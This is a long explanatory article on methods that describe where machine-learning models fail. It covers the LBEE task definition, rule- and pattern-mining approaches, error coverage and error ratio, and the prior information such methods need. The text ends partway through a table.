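# Explaining model errors in natural language without predefined error categories or user annotations

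## Model errors and the ways people have described them

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples rather than from hand-written rules. Every such model makes errors on new inputs. Developers want to know where and why these errors occur so they can decide which data to collect, which uses to rule out and what to repair. An error description is a sentence that proposes an answer, such as "the model does badly on photographs taken at night". People have long written these descriptions themselves after reading through wrong outputs or testing a suspicion. Newer research tries to generate them automatically, without predefined error types or errors that people have labelled by type.

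### One error, many errors and a failure mode

A semantic segmentation model assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. Developers might train such a model on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from clear days, and then test it at night, in fog and in tunnels. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *What could go wrong?*, and their model performed clearly below its average in conditions that included night scenes and tunnels.

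*ACDC* (2021) measured the loss on a new set of street images taken in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labelling assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over all classes. HRNet, a strong network at the time, scored 80.4 per cent on Cityscapes, but the Cityscapes-trained version scored 44.8 per cent in rain, 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 20.6 at night. Newer models lose less. According to the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), large pretrained networks have brought significant progress, but in *FRIEREN* (2025) a Cityscapes model still drops from 81.86 per cent on Cityscapes to 61.85 on the adverse-condition images.

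A developer can learn almost nothing from a single error, such as a pedestrian labelled as a pole in one photograph, because many things about the photograph could be responsible. Random errors have no common source. One might come from a smear on the lens and another from a wrong entry in the answer key. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, regard random errors that stem from noise in the process itself as fairly benign. A failure mode is a condition or fault, shared by many cases, under which the model does clearly worse than its average. Night is a failure mode for the street-scene model. Whether fog is one depends on which images are included in the average, because HRNet's score in fog is far below its daylight score but slightly above its 35.3 per cent for the adverse images as a whole.

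Whether failures share a reason matters for repair. *Grouping the Stochastic Machine* (2026), on the reliability of AI systems, compares four failures that share one reason with four that each have a different reason. The pass rate can be the same in both cases, but adding one rule removes all the failures in the first case, while no single rule does so in the second. An earlier version of the paper relied on the pass rate alone and attributed a gap to scatter, but in a replication one rule closed that gap completely.

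### What accuracy figures and heat maps leave out

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that an accuracy figure is a weighted average dominated by the largest groups. Suppose, in an invented example, that a test set holds 950 day images and 50 night images, and the model labels 90 per cent of pixels correctly by day but only 30 per cent at night. The overall accuracy is 87 per cent, and a developer who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that the model mislabels most pixels at night. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the established term for this problem, hidden stratification, and gives a medical example in which high overall accuracy can mask a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer subtype.

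The obvious remedy is to divide the inputs into slices, groups that share a property, and score each slice separately. Even then, the choice of score can hide differences between slices. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) illustrates how face recognition can be equally accurate for two groups of people while its rates of false matches and missed matches differ widely between them. The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to think of each slice first, so a developer who never thought of tunnels will not have a separate score for them.

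A heat map colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the model's output. On a night photograph, it might mark the area around an unlit pedestrian. Csurka and colleagues object that such methods explain a failure on one particular image, whereas a developer needs the pattern over a whole set. To find that pattern, somebody would have to compare several hundred heat maps and notice what the photographs have in common. Darkness would be hard to notice this way because it isn't located in any one region.

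Text has the same problem. Hedderich and colleagues applied Anchors, a method that explains one prediction at a time, to the errors of a model that finds names in sentences. Anchors took several days on modern GPUs and returned about 4,100 distinct patterns, many of them redundant or specific to a single sentence.

### Sorting errors by hand

Researchers have traditionally looked for what failures have in common by reading a sample of wrong outputs, inventing categories as they read, and reporting the proportion of the sample in each. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, surveyed ten papers that did this for language tasks. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5, and often covered less than 5 per cent of the model's errors.

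Vague category definitions are a bigger problem than small samples. Wu and colleagues also asked ten people with experience of question-answering models to reproduce a published category, "imprecise answer boundaries", which the original researchers had assigned by hand to some of 50 errors. One participant took it to mean that the predicted answer is off by at most two words or word pieces on either side, which covers 22.1 per cent of all the model's errors. Another required a high word overlap without an exact match, which covers 13.8 per cent. Across participants, the category's share ranged from 13.8 to 45.2 per cent of all errors, yet they rated the fidelity of their own versions at 4.8 out of 5 on average. So a category that everyone thinks they understand can differ threefold in size between readers, and a percentage in an error table means little without the category's exact definition.

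Researchers still often sort errors by hand. For example, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains language models, which are networks trained to continue text by predicting the next word or word fragment, to describe a model's internal features. The paper scores these descriptions with an LLM judge, a language model that receives an output, often with a reference answer, and decides whether it is right. The researchers then read 100 descriptions with a score of zero and sorted them into five categories. They attributed 43.5 per cent of the cases to poor reference labels and 11 per cent to mistakes by the judge. They considered only 27 per cent to be genuine errors of the model under test, and attributed most of the remainder to features that are active too rarely to characterise. Reading the cases was useful because it showed that most of the apparent failures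 came from the reference labels and the judge.

A language model can also sort the errors. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-4o a list of five categories for wrong answers about images, including "object blindness" (the model misses a prominent object) and "prior bias" (the answer is plausible for such scenes but doesn't depend on the actual picture). This scales well, but the categories describe only the form of the wrong answer. The counts would not show, for example, whether every case of object blindness came from a photograph taken at night.

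### Querying for a suspected cause

Wu and colleagues built a tool, also called Errudite, to address these faults. Users write a hypothesis as a query in a small formal language, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long" (a token is a word or word piece). The tool then applies the query to every input, including those the model got right.

Their main example concerns BiDAF, a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. Asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series Doctor Who, it chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 theme, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten participants independently suspected that BiDAF recognises that the answer must be a person but is distracted by other people named in the passage. A query for wrong answers of the same type as the right one found 192 cases, or 5.7 per cent of all errors. Someone who read only the errors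 would probably have accepted this explanation, but it looks weaker once correct answers are included. BiDAF's exact-match rate is 68 per cent overall, 79 per cent on passages that contain potential distractors, and 88 per cent when the model has also picked an answer of the right type. Many errors involve distractors, but their presence does not predict poor performance.

Errudite can also rewrite inputs. Replacing the wrongly chosen words with a meaningless "#" in the 192 cases led to the correct answer in 48 per cent of them. In 29 per cent the model gave a different wrong answer, almost always another distractor, and in 23 per cent it kept selecting the same place in the text. These results show that distraction caused many of these errors, though not all, which counting cases could not have established.

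Errudite does not supply the hypothesis, so its user has to suspect distractors before writing the query, just as the developer of the street-scene model has to think of tunnels.

### Learning rules and word patterns

Several groups therefore let an algorithm search for the conditions. They generally run the model on data with known answers, mark each of its answers as right or wrong, describe each input by a list of features, and fit a second, readable model that predicts the mark from the features.

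Misra, Liu and Mahmud (2021), in *Accountable Error Characterization*, did this for a classifier that had learned to recognise positive, neutral and negative sentiment from film reviews. It correctly labelled 60.09 per cent of 11,664 tweets about airlines. The second model was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and its features were counts of items such as emotion words, names, dates, question openings and grammatical relations. The method produced a ranked list of features, including second-person words, question words, "thanks", "no" and mentions of time, and a list of tweets with an estimated probability of error for each. The tweet "now on hold for 90 minutes", which the classifier had labelled neutral and people negative, received 0.82.

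Misra and colleagues compared their ranking with the simpler method of picking the tweets on which the classifier was least certain. Among the top 30 tweets, their method found errors at a rate of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the simpler method, but among the top 10 it did worse, at 0.7 compared with 0.8. These gaps amount to one to three tweets each, so the comparison doesn't establish much. The ranked list also doesn't explain the errors. A developer who sees that "time" ranks high still doesn't know whether the classifier makes more errors on tweets that mention times, or why it would. The developer could guess that the classifier never learned that 90 minutes on hold is bad, but the method doesn't supply that explanation.

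*Towards Automated Error Analysis* (Gao, Singh and Mooney, 2022) describes errors with rules that are easier to read. The paper studies ViLBERT, a model that answers questions about pictures. It describes each case by the words of the question and answer, the objects that a detector found in the image, a machine-written caption, and more general terms for these words from a dictionary of word relations. One learned rule covers "what" questions that contain "letter". These make up 0.404 per cent of cases, and ViLBERT gets 82.7 per cent of them wrong. In a typical case, the question was about the letters on some umbrellas, and ViLBERT answered "white" instead of "wwf". From this rule and others about websites and street signs, Gao and colleagues concluded that the model cannot read text in images. They then sent such questions to a system built for reading text, which raised accuracy from 69.64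 to 69.82 per cent. The 404 rules for ViLBERT covered 14.1 per cent of its errors, while 81 rules for a second model, which answers common-sense questions, covered 60.8 per cent.

Long lists of rules tend to repeat themselves. PREMISE, the algorithm of Hedderich and colleagues, looks for a small set of word patterns by way of data compression. Let $N_-$ be the number of wrongly answered inputs and $N_+$ the number of correctly answered ones, and let a pattern occur in $n_-$ and $n_+$ of them. Recording where it occurs, without regard to right and wrong, costs

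$$\log_2 \binom{N_- + N_+}{n_- + n_+}$$

bits. Recording it separately for the two groups costs

$$\log_2 \binom{N_-}{n_-} + \log_2 \binom{N_+}{n_+}.$$

With five wrong and five right answers, a pattern found in all the wrong ones and none of the right ones takes 8 bits to encode the first way and 0 the second. A pattern found in two wrong answers and three right ones takes 8 bits the first way and 6.6 the second. PREMISE adds a pattern only if the saving exceeds the bits needed to write the pattern down, which excludes both coincidences and near-duplicates. Patterns can combine words and allow alternatives. For a question-answering model, PREMISE found "how" with "many" (*how many elephants are there*) and "what" with any of "color", "colors" or "colour". PREMISE returned 190 patterns for the name-finding errors on which Anchors had returned about 4,100.

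All of these outputs stay within a vocabulary that somebody chose beforehand, and a word that predicts errors need not describe the fault behind them. *iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) presents a tool that searches for words associated with a high error rate. In one example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was trained on government documents and applied to travel texts, and the tool found the rule "contains *island*". The errors in that group look unrelated to each other and have little to do with islands. In one, the model may not connect a botanical estate with flowers; in another, it may not know that Milos is not in Africa; a third seems to involve the link between a financial centre and banks, although "financial" occurs more than 1,000 times in the training data. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that single words lose their context: a review that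 calls a book "not her best work" can use nearly the same words as one that calls it her best and urges people not to miss it.

The limit is even clearer for photographs. A street scene contains no words to count, so the features must come from another source, such as an object detector. If the detector lists only cars and pedestrians, the features will not include darkness.

### Vectors, clusters and confidence

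Later methods replace the hand-made features with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained network computes for each input so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. iSEA already used embeddings to draw a map of its documents. Those containing "medicare" were close together because they covered similar topics, while the documents for another rule were scattered.

In a joint embedding space, images and sentences share one set of coordinates. CLIP, the best-known example, has one network for images and another for text. Both are trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and a sentence that fits it land close together. A photograph of a dark street should lie nearer to "an image taken at night" than to "an image taken at noon", although nobody defined a feature for night. CLIP is a vision-language model, a term that also covers models that take an image and write text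 about it.

Clustering automatically divides vectors into groups, or clusters, whose members lie close together. The algorithm receives only the vectors and, usually, the number of clusters, so the clusters have no predefined meaning. The average of the vectors in a cluster is called its prototype and represents the whole cluster. If night photographs of streets form a cluster, a program can compare candidate sentences with its prototype instead of with every photograph.

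All this presupposes some way to tell which inputs go badly. With correct answers at hand one can simply check. Without them, Csurka and colleagues fall back on the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own prediction, or on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.16 bits, and three equal probabilities give 1.58 bits. An input with high entropy is probably hard for the model, but the signal is imperfect because a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong class. *ACDC* tested a related use of confidence, with a score that rewards low confidence on pixels too degraded to label and penalises it elsewhere. DeepLabv3+, another segmentation network, scored 67.8 when its highest class probability was used as the confidence and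 70.0 when every pixel was treated as fully certain.

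## The task stated exactly

Language-Based Error Explainability (LBEE) is the task of finding sentences that describe the inputs on which a model underperforms. Some earlier methods also produced such sentences, but Csurka and colleagues made them the required output and gave a formula that determines which are right.

### The LBEE definition

The definition starts from a trained model, a set of images $X$ and a sentence set $S$, which is a list of candidate sentences such as "an image taken at night". For street scenes, Csurka and colleagues wrote 148 candidates by hand. A function $\omega(x)$ gives the model's performance on image $x$. It can be 1 or 0 for a right or wrong classification, or the intersection-over-union score for a segmentation. A second function, $\Gamma(x,s)$, equals 1 if sentence $s$ fits image $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The images that a sentence fits, and the model's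 mean performance on them, are then

$$X_s = \{x \in X : \Gamma(x,s) = 1\}, \qquad \omega^{s} = \frac{1}{|X_s|}\sum_{x \in X_s} \omega(x).$$

The mean $\omega^s$ is the sentence's hardness score. The name is slightly confusing, because a low score means a hard condition. A sentence describes a failure mode if its hardness score lies more than a margin $\beta$ below the model's mean over all images, $\omega^{\text{avg}}$. The target set contains every such sentence:

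$$S^*_\beta = \{s \in S : \omega^{s} < \omega^{\text{avg}} - \beta\}.$$

By default, $\beta$ is 0.2 times the standard deviation of $\omega(x)$ over the images. A larger $\beta$ keeps only the more severe conditions.

In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The margin is 0.04, so a sentence needs a hardness score below 0.66 to qualify. Night images average 0.55, so night qualifies. The model also does slightly worse than usual on fog images, but their average of 0.68 is too high for fog to qualify.

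Computing the target set requires the model's true performance, and therefore correct answers for the images. An LBEE method may have to work without those answers. It makes its own selection from $S$, which researchers then compare with the target set.

Fog is a borderline case. Csurka and colleagues took one segmentation model trained on Cityscapes and tested it on three other datasets. The sentence about fog qualifies on WildDash 2, a set of difficult driving images, and on IDD, a set of Indian street scenes. On ACDC, a set of adverse-condition images, fog and rain narrowly miss the margin because the average is already low. Csurka and colleagues suggest that one could treat a method's choice of fog or rain on ACDC as a less severe false positive.

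The function $\Gamma$ causes more trouble. Csurka and colleagues use a dataset's annotations where suitable ones exist. Otherwise, they turn each sentence into a yes-or-no question, ask two visual question-answering models, and count the sentence as fitting the image only if both answer yes. They checked this procedure on WildDash 2 against annotations for 74 classes, such as tunnels and traffic lights. It found 37.7 per cent of the true fits and wrongly accepted 9.5 per cent of the non-fits. Such error rates can change the target set. If 50 of the 1,000 images in the invented example show night, the procedure would accept about 19 of them and about 90 others, and night's hardness score would be 0.68 instead of 0.55. Night is probably easier to recognise than the average class, and it did qualify on all three collections, but a rarer or subtler condition could easily drop out of the target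 set.

### Few images, near-synonyms and combinations

Csurka and colleagues set no minimum number of images that a sentence must fit, so one that fits only three qualifies if the mean of those three is low enough. That is correct as a statement about the three images. But they define $X$ as a sample from a wider distribution, and developers want to know about images they haven't seen yet.

It is possible to work out how often luck alone would be enough. Assume that a sentence has nothing to do with performance, so that the $n$ images it fits amount to a random draw. Their mean varies around the overall mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over single images. Since the margin is $0.2\sigma$, the $\sigma$ cancels, and the probability of qualifying is roughly

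$$\Phi(-0.2\sqrt{n}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For three images this gives 36 per cent, and for 25 images 16 per cent. It takes about 68 images to bring the probability down to 5 per cent. If all 148 street-scene sentences were irrelevant and fitted three images each, about 54 of them would still enter the target set.

One result on ACDC may be a case of this. The description "An image with rickshaw on the road" qualifies there but not on the Indian collection, where rickshaws are presumably much more common. A few images could produce that result by chance, or because the question-answering models mistook something else for a rickshaw.

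*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a parallel definition for language models that guards against small groups. The desired output is a weakness profile, a set of sentences naming capabilities on which the model does badly. The method arranges test questions in a tree that runs from general capabilities to specific ones, and stops descending once a group falls below a minimum size. It reports a capability only if the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold $\tau$ that the user chooses. Significance is judged by a binomial test, which gives the probability of so few correct answers if the true accuracy were $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 0.5, three wrong answers out of three have a probability of 0.125, so no group of three can be reported at the usual 5 per cent level. When many such tests are run, some groups will still be reported by chance. *EvalTree* doesn't correct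 for this, and leaves any adjustment to the choice of $\tau$.

Near-synonyms cause a different problem. Csurka and colleagues had a language model write 1,016 candidate sentences, including "mesmerizing moonlight", "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight" alongside "taken at night". These four fit much the same images and have similar hardness scores, so either all of them qualify for the target set or none do. The number of sentences in the target set therefore doesn't show how many failure modes the model has. Near-synonyms also distort comparisons between methods. If a target set has eight sentences and five are wordings for night, a method that returns one of those five and the three others has found every failure mode but only four of the eight sentences. A method that returns just the five wordings for night gets a higher count, even though it has found only one failure mode. *EvalTree*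 avoids this because the groups it reports never share a question.

Some conditions are hard only in combination. In a second invented example, the mean score is again 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.20. Of 1,000 images, 200 show a low sun and 200 show a wet road, including 20 that show both. The model scores 0.45 on those 20, perhaps because of glare, and 0.705 on everything else. Low sun and wet road each have a hardness score of 0.68, so neither qualifies. Only a sentence that names both would enter the target set, and only if $S$ contained it.

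Csurka and colleagues included combined sentences in one experiment. They trained image classifiers on photographs in which each class nearly always had the same background, such as boats and other "waterways" in water. Boats are easy to classify in water but plants are hard, so a sentence that only says "in the water" would average over both. The 130 candidate sentences for this task therefore include combinations such as "A photo of a cactus in the water". Pairing the 148 street-scene sentences in the same way would add 10,878 candidates. Most would fit very few images, so they would often qualify by chance.

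The opposite mistake is to accept a description that is too broad. If a model fails at abstract algebra but handles the four basic operations well, its accuracy on "algebra" as a whole may still fall below the threshold. *EvalTree* handles this case by reporting a capability only if the model's accuracy is also significantly below the threshold on every sufficiently large sub-capability directly beneath it. Otherwise, it looks further down the tree. LBEE has no such rule, so "algebra" and "abstract algebra" would both enter the target set.

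### Error coverage and error ratio

A sentence in the LBEE target set may account for half of the model's errors or for almost none. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, needed to know the difference, because they wanted to identify the failure patterns worth teaching to people who use a language model. They divide a dataset into the items the model gets wrong, $D_w$, and those it gets right, $D_c$. For a group $G$ of items that share a property, they define

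$$\text{error coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|D_w|}, \qquad \text{error ratio}(G) = \frac{|G \cap D_w|}{|G \cap D_c|}.$$

Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones, so a ratio of 0.5 means one answer in three is wrong, and a ratio of 1 means one in two is wrong.

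Improving one of the two usually worsens the other. The table lists error descriptions, from broadest to narrowest, for an invented model that gets 200 of 1,000 maths questions wrong.

| Description | Questions | Wrong | Error coverage | Error ratio | Hardness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any maths question | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Needs more than one step | 700 | 180 | 90% | 0.35 | 0.74 |
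| Multi-step, with fractions | 300 | 120 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| The same, with unlike denominators | 80 | 60 | 30% | 3 | 0.25 |
| The same, with three-digit denominators | 12 | 11 | 5.5% | 11 | 0.08 |

A user who avoids the model for every question with more than one step avoids 180 errors but gives up 520 correct answers, while one who avoids it only for the narrowest group gives up one correct answer but still meets 189 errors. Stringham and colleagues want both quantities to be "high enough", which they define only relative to the application. They suggest that in medical diagnosis, one error in four may already deserve a warning. One method they test looks for groups with a high product of the two quantities. In this table, the product is highest for the 80 questions with unlike denominators.

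When every answer is either right or wrong, the error ratio $r$ carries the same information as the LBEE hardness score, which equals $1/(1+r)$. The LBEE cut-off depends on the model's average, whereas an error ratio of 0.5 always means an accuracy of two thirds. For a model with an accuracy of 92 per cent, the default LBEE margin is about 5 percentage points, so a group qualifies once its accuracy falls below roughly 87 per cent. Under the error-ratio criterion of Stringham and colleagues, its accuracy would have to fall to 67 per cent. A very accurate model can therefore have LBEE failure modes but no group that meets the error-ratio criterion.

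### Shared conditions, single errors and faulty outputs

Both definitions concern what a set of errors has in common. People who ask for an explanation of a model's errors often want to know something else, such as why the model misjudged a particular input or what is wrong with a text it produced.

GPT-4o's results on school maths problems illustrate the difference between a condition that errors share, a fault in the output, and the cause of an error. For *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) generated 4,900 problems, each tied to a specific skill in the American curriculum from kindergarten to eighth grade. GPT-4o solved 92 per cent of them, more than any other model tested, but ranked 22nd on pairs of simultaneous linear equations. "Simultaneous linear equations" is therefore a condition that many of its errors share. Mishra and colleagues also report that GPT-4o tends to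 rely too much on decimal approximations when it works with fractions. That is a fault in the output, which one finds by comparing the working with a correct solution. Neither observation explains why GPT-4o switched to decimals on one problem and not on another. To learn that, one would have to change the problem, for instance by replacing the fractions with whole numbers, and see whether the behaviour changes.

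The distinction affects the repair, because a developer who knows only the shared condition might collect more training examples of simultaneous equations when the model might need practice in exact arithmetic. For images, Csurka and colleagues distinguish LBEE from heat maps and from methods that write a rationale for any prediction, right or wrong. An LBEE sentence such as "taken at night" may be true of a whole group of images without explaining why the model mistook one pedestrian for a pole.

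### Whether describable failure modes exist

The task assumes that errors cluster under conditions that someone could describe in words. If they were spread thinly across hundreds of unrelated circumstances, a sentence would qualify as an explanation only by chance.

For images, the clearest evidence comes from WildDash 2, where annotations replace the unreliable question-answering models. Five of 74 sentences qualified at the default margin: those about tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. In the larger hand-written set, sentences about night, dusk and tunnels qualified on all three street-scene collections, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

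Stringham and colleagues tested the presupposition for language models. They grouped questions by the datasets' existing labels and counted the groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5. On MathCAMPS, where the labels are curriculum skills, GPT-4o had one such group, containing 11.2 per cent of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, containing 37.6 per cent. Claude 3 Opus had four, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku had seven each. The dataset has 49 skill labels, so an average label covers about 2 per cent of the problems. The errors of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo are therefore far more concentrated than chance would produce.

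These counts probably understate how concentrated the errors are, because Stringham and colleagues excluded simultaneous equations, where accuracy was 0 per cent, to keep the extreme value from skewing the analysis. If that skill has about 100 problems, the average for a skill, and GPT-4o got them all wrong, it accounts for about a quarter of GPT-4o's roughly 390 errors. The accuracies reported by Mishra and colleagues are consistent with this. GPT-4o solved 64 per cent of the eighth-grade problems, which cover three skills. If each skill has the same number of problems and GPT-4o solved none in one of them, it must have averaged 96 per cent on the other two. A score of exactly zero is also a reason to check the marking, because rounded decimals may have been marked wrong where the reference answer was a fraction.

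Weak groups can also be specific to a model. The small models phi-2 and Gemma 7B have almost the same overall accuracy on MathCAMPS, 63 and 62 per cent, but phi-2 compares two fractions correctly 90 per cent of the time and Gemma 7B only 19 per cent. So Gemma 7B's low score can't simply be due to the topic being hard for every model.

The results are less clear on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, all five mathematics subjects reached the cut-off, so together they contain all the mathematics errors. This shows that the model was bad at mathematics, but it doesn't separate a weak part from a strong one. If the average is taken over the mathematics questions, the LBEE criterion could not have selected all five, because they can't all be below their own average. In the health subjects, two groups qualified, containing 36.7 per cent of the errors.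 In history and biology, none did. Stringham and colleagues point out that finding no groups shows only that the existing labels don't match any failure pattern, and that other groups may exist.

Even where groups qualified on MathCAMPS, most of the errors counted lay outside them (88.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 62.4 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo). The labels also came from people who had sorted school mathematics long before anyone tested these models, so their success doesn't show that an algorithm could find and name the groups unaided. Stringham and colleagues tested that separately, with mixed results. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are several generations behind the models in use in 2026, so the particular groups have little practical value now. *EvalTree* reports that GPT-4o mini, a model of the same period, solved 75.1 per cent of competition problems about combinations and arrangements but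 only 49.1 per cent of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

Evidence from somewhat newer models complicates the picture. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put each question at least 30 times to models that reason at length before answering, among them Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. They then split the error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes:

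$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i},$$

where the sums run over the questions. Take an invented question with four options. A model that chooses the same wrong option in all 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0. If it is right in 20 runs and spreads the other 10 almost evenly over the three wrong options, the figure is about 0.78 when one measures error by squared distance, one of the measures that Hägele and colleagues tried.

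On science questions and programming tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and, if anything, went the other way.

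High variance doesn't rule out failure modes as LBEE defines them. A model can give a different wrong answer every time and still have a low average score on a describable kind of question. High variance does make a single run a poor basis for finding such groups, because the model would get a partly different set of questions wrong in the next run. For models that reason at length, a hardness score is more dependable if $\omega(x)$ is averaged over several attempts at the same input.

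## What a method may know in advance

The LBEE definition determines which sentences are correct, but methods differ in how much information they need to find them. A method without predefined error categories starts with no list of error types, and one without user annotations has no errors that a person has marked by type. Both kinds of method may still have the correct answers to the model's own task, and usually do.

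### Five kinds of prior information

A method can draw on five kinds of information besides the model and its inputs:

- a list of error types, such as the five categories of wrong answer that GPT-4o received in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*;
- attribute or group labels, which record properties of the inputs, such as "night" for a photograph or a curriculum skill for a maths problem;
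- task labels, the correct answers, which show that an output is wrong but not what kind of error it is;
- a sentence set, from which the method picks its descriptions;
- the knowledge inside an auxiliary model, such as CLIP's ability to match night photographs with the word "night".

CLIP, the auxiliary model, learned from captions that people wrote long before anyone tested the street-scene model. This human input is easy to overlook because the user doesn't have to write any of it. In specialist fields, somebody has to gather the equivalent of those captions. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) present *Domino*, a method that groups a classifier's errors and then picks a phrase for each group. For brain recordings, they trained their own joint embedding on recordings paired with medical reports. They also warn that embeddings trained on web data may reflect societal biases, and ask whether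 this makes some underrepresented groups less likely to show up as a failing slice.

Researchers often score a method with labels that aren't among its inputs, and this has caused some confusion about what the method requires. Domino and a later method, FACTS, both need task labels, but neither needs the error types in advance, although Csurka and colleagues write that they assume correct answers or prior knowledge of the error types to look for. Domino uses group labels only for scoring, and Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, explicitly treat the relevant attributes as unknown. FACTS does assume that the fault takes a particular form, in which the classifier relies on a property that is easier to learn than the class itself and that mostly accompanies one class (in at least about 70 per cent of cases in the paper's experiments). For example, sky mostly accompanies aeroplanes,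 so a classifier that relies on the sky will do badly on aeroplanes parked on the ground. FACTS isn't designed for errors with a different origin, such as wrong training labels.

The table compares these methods with SEEED, which sorts errors in chatbot dialogues (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025, *Towards Automated Error Discovery*). LBEE has two rows because its requirements change on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

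| Method | List of error types | Attribute labels | Task labels | Sentence set | Auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEE on street scenes, Csurka and colleagues | No | No | Optional | Yes | OpenCLIP |
| LBEE on ImageNet, Csurka and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | OpenCLIP |
| Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | CLIP or a medical equivalent |
| FACTS, Yenamandra and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | CLIP, optionally a captioning model |
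| SEEED, Petrak and colleagues | Part of one, with labelled errors | No | Assumes every dialogue ends in an error | No | Llama 3.1 and BERT |

### Whether a sentence set is a hidden list of categories

A sentence set differs from a list of error types because its writer doesn't need to know where the model fails. For example, "an image of a tunnel" describes an input, whether or not the model fails in tunnels. But an LBEE method can only return sentences from the set. Csurka and colleagues describe the hand-written set as the work of an expert user who can foresee the main difficulties, and the method as selecting the sentences that confirm the user's concerns. This is fairly close to Errudite, whose users had to suspect a cause before they could query it, but an LBEE user can list 148 suspicions at once instead of testing them one by one.

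Csurka and colleagues tested how much the set of sentences matters by running their methods on WildDash 2 with three sets. They built the smallest from the dataset's metadata, turning 74 of its 81 annotated classes into sentences such as "An image showing a tunnel". The middle set has 148 hand-written sentences and also covers weather, lighting and image faults such as motion blur. For the largest set, they gave GPT-3.5 the context and a sentence pattern and asked for lists of weather conditions, vehicles, urban objects, times of day and road conditions, which produced 1,016 sentences.

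Two of the four selection methods found all five metadata-based sentences in the target set except the one about buses, and the other two also missed the one about bridges. According to Csurka and colleagues, these conditions appeared in too few of the images in the clusters. All four methods also returned many sentences outside the target set. Finding three or four of the five is less impressive than it sounds, because each method picks three sentences for each of 15 clusters, or up to 45 in total, and a random choice of 45 out of the 74 sentences would contain three of the five on average. Some clusters probably picked the same sentences, which would make the real selections smaller and lower the number expected by chance.

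The metadata-based set has a more basic weakness. Its sentences mainly name objects and other annotated classes, so a method has little chance of reporting night, dusk or fog, which are failure modes on WildDash 2. Csurka and colleagues conclude that these sentences cannot describe the hard clusters in enough detail.

The 1,016 generated sentences did about as well as the hand-written ones on the share of chosen sentences that name a failure mode and on cluster coverage, the share of a cluster's images that a sentence fits. They include most of the hand-written sentences, so a language model can apparently do much of the listing that an expert would otherwise do. However, the methods found a much smaller share of the target set, because the generated sentences include near-synonyms for night and a method can return at most 45 sentences. If, hypothetically, 200 of the 1,016 sentences qualified,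 even a perfect method could return only 22.5 per cent of them.

GPT-3.5 also produced useless candidates, including "pajama weather" and a "dystopian road". Those that fit no image are harmless, but a vague one such as "an unpredictable road" is more of a problem. The question-answering models may match it to a few images, and a group that small can easily fall below the cut-off by chance.

No comparison of this kind can reveal a condition that all three sets omit. The target set contains only sentences from the sentence set, so if no sentence mentions tunnels, a method can fail to report them without lowering its score. If the only qualifying sentence is about night, a method that returns just that sentence gets a perfect score, however many other failure modes the model has.

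Csurka and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence set might omit unexpected reasons for failure. They suggest captioning every image under test and using the captions as candidates, but consider this too resource-intensive. Each new collection would also need captioning, and someone would have to merge the duplicates. Captions would widen the choice of candidates, although a captioning model would probably describe a bus more readily than low contrast. A sentence set limits which conditions a method can report, but it is less restrictive than a list of error types because it doesn't specify which conditions are hard.

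### Replacing task labels with model confidence

When correct answers are missing, Csurka and colleagues divide the images by the entropy of the model's output. An image goes into the hard set if its entropy is more than 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, and into the easy set if it is more than 0.2 below. The rest are left out.

A hypothetical model that is confidently wrong in tunnels illustrates how confident errors affect this split. For simplicity, all images from the same condition have the same score and entropy.

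| Condition | Images | Score | Entropy | Assigned to |
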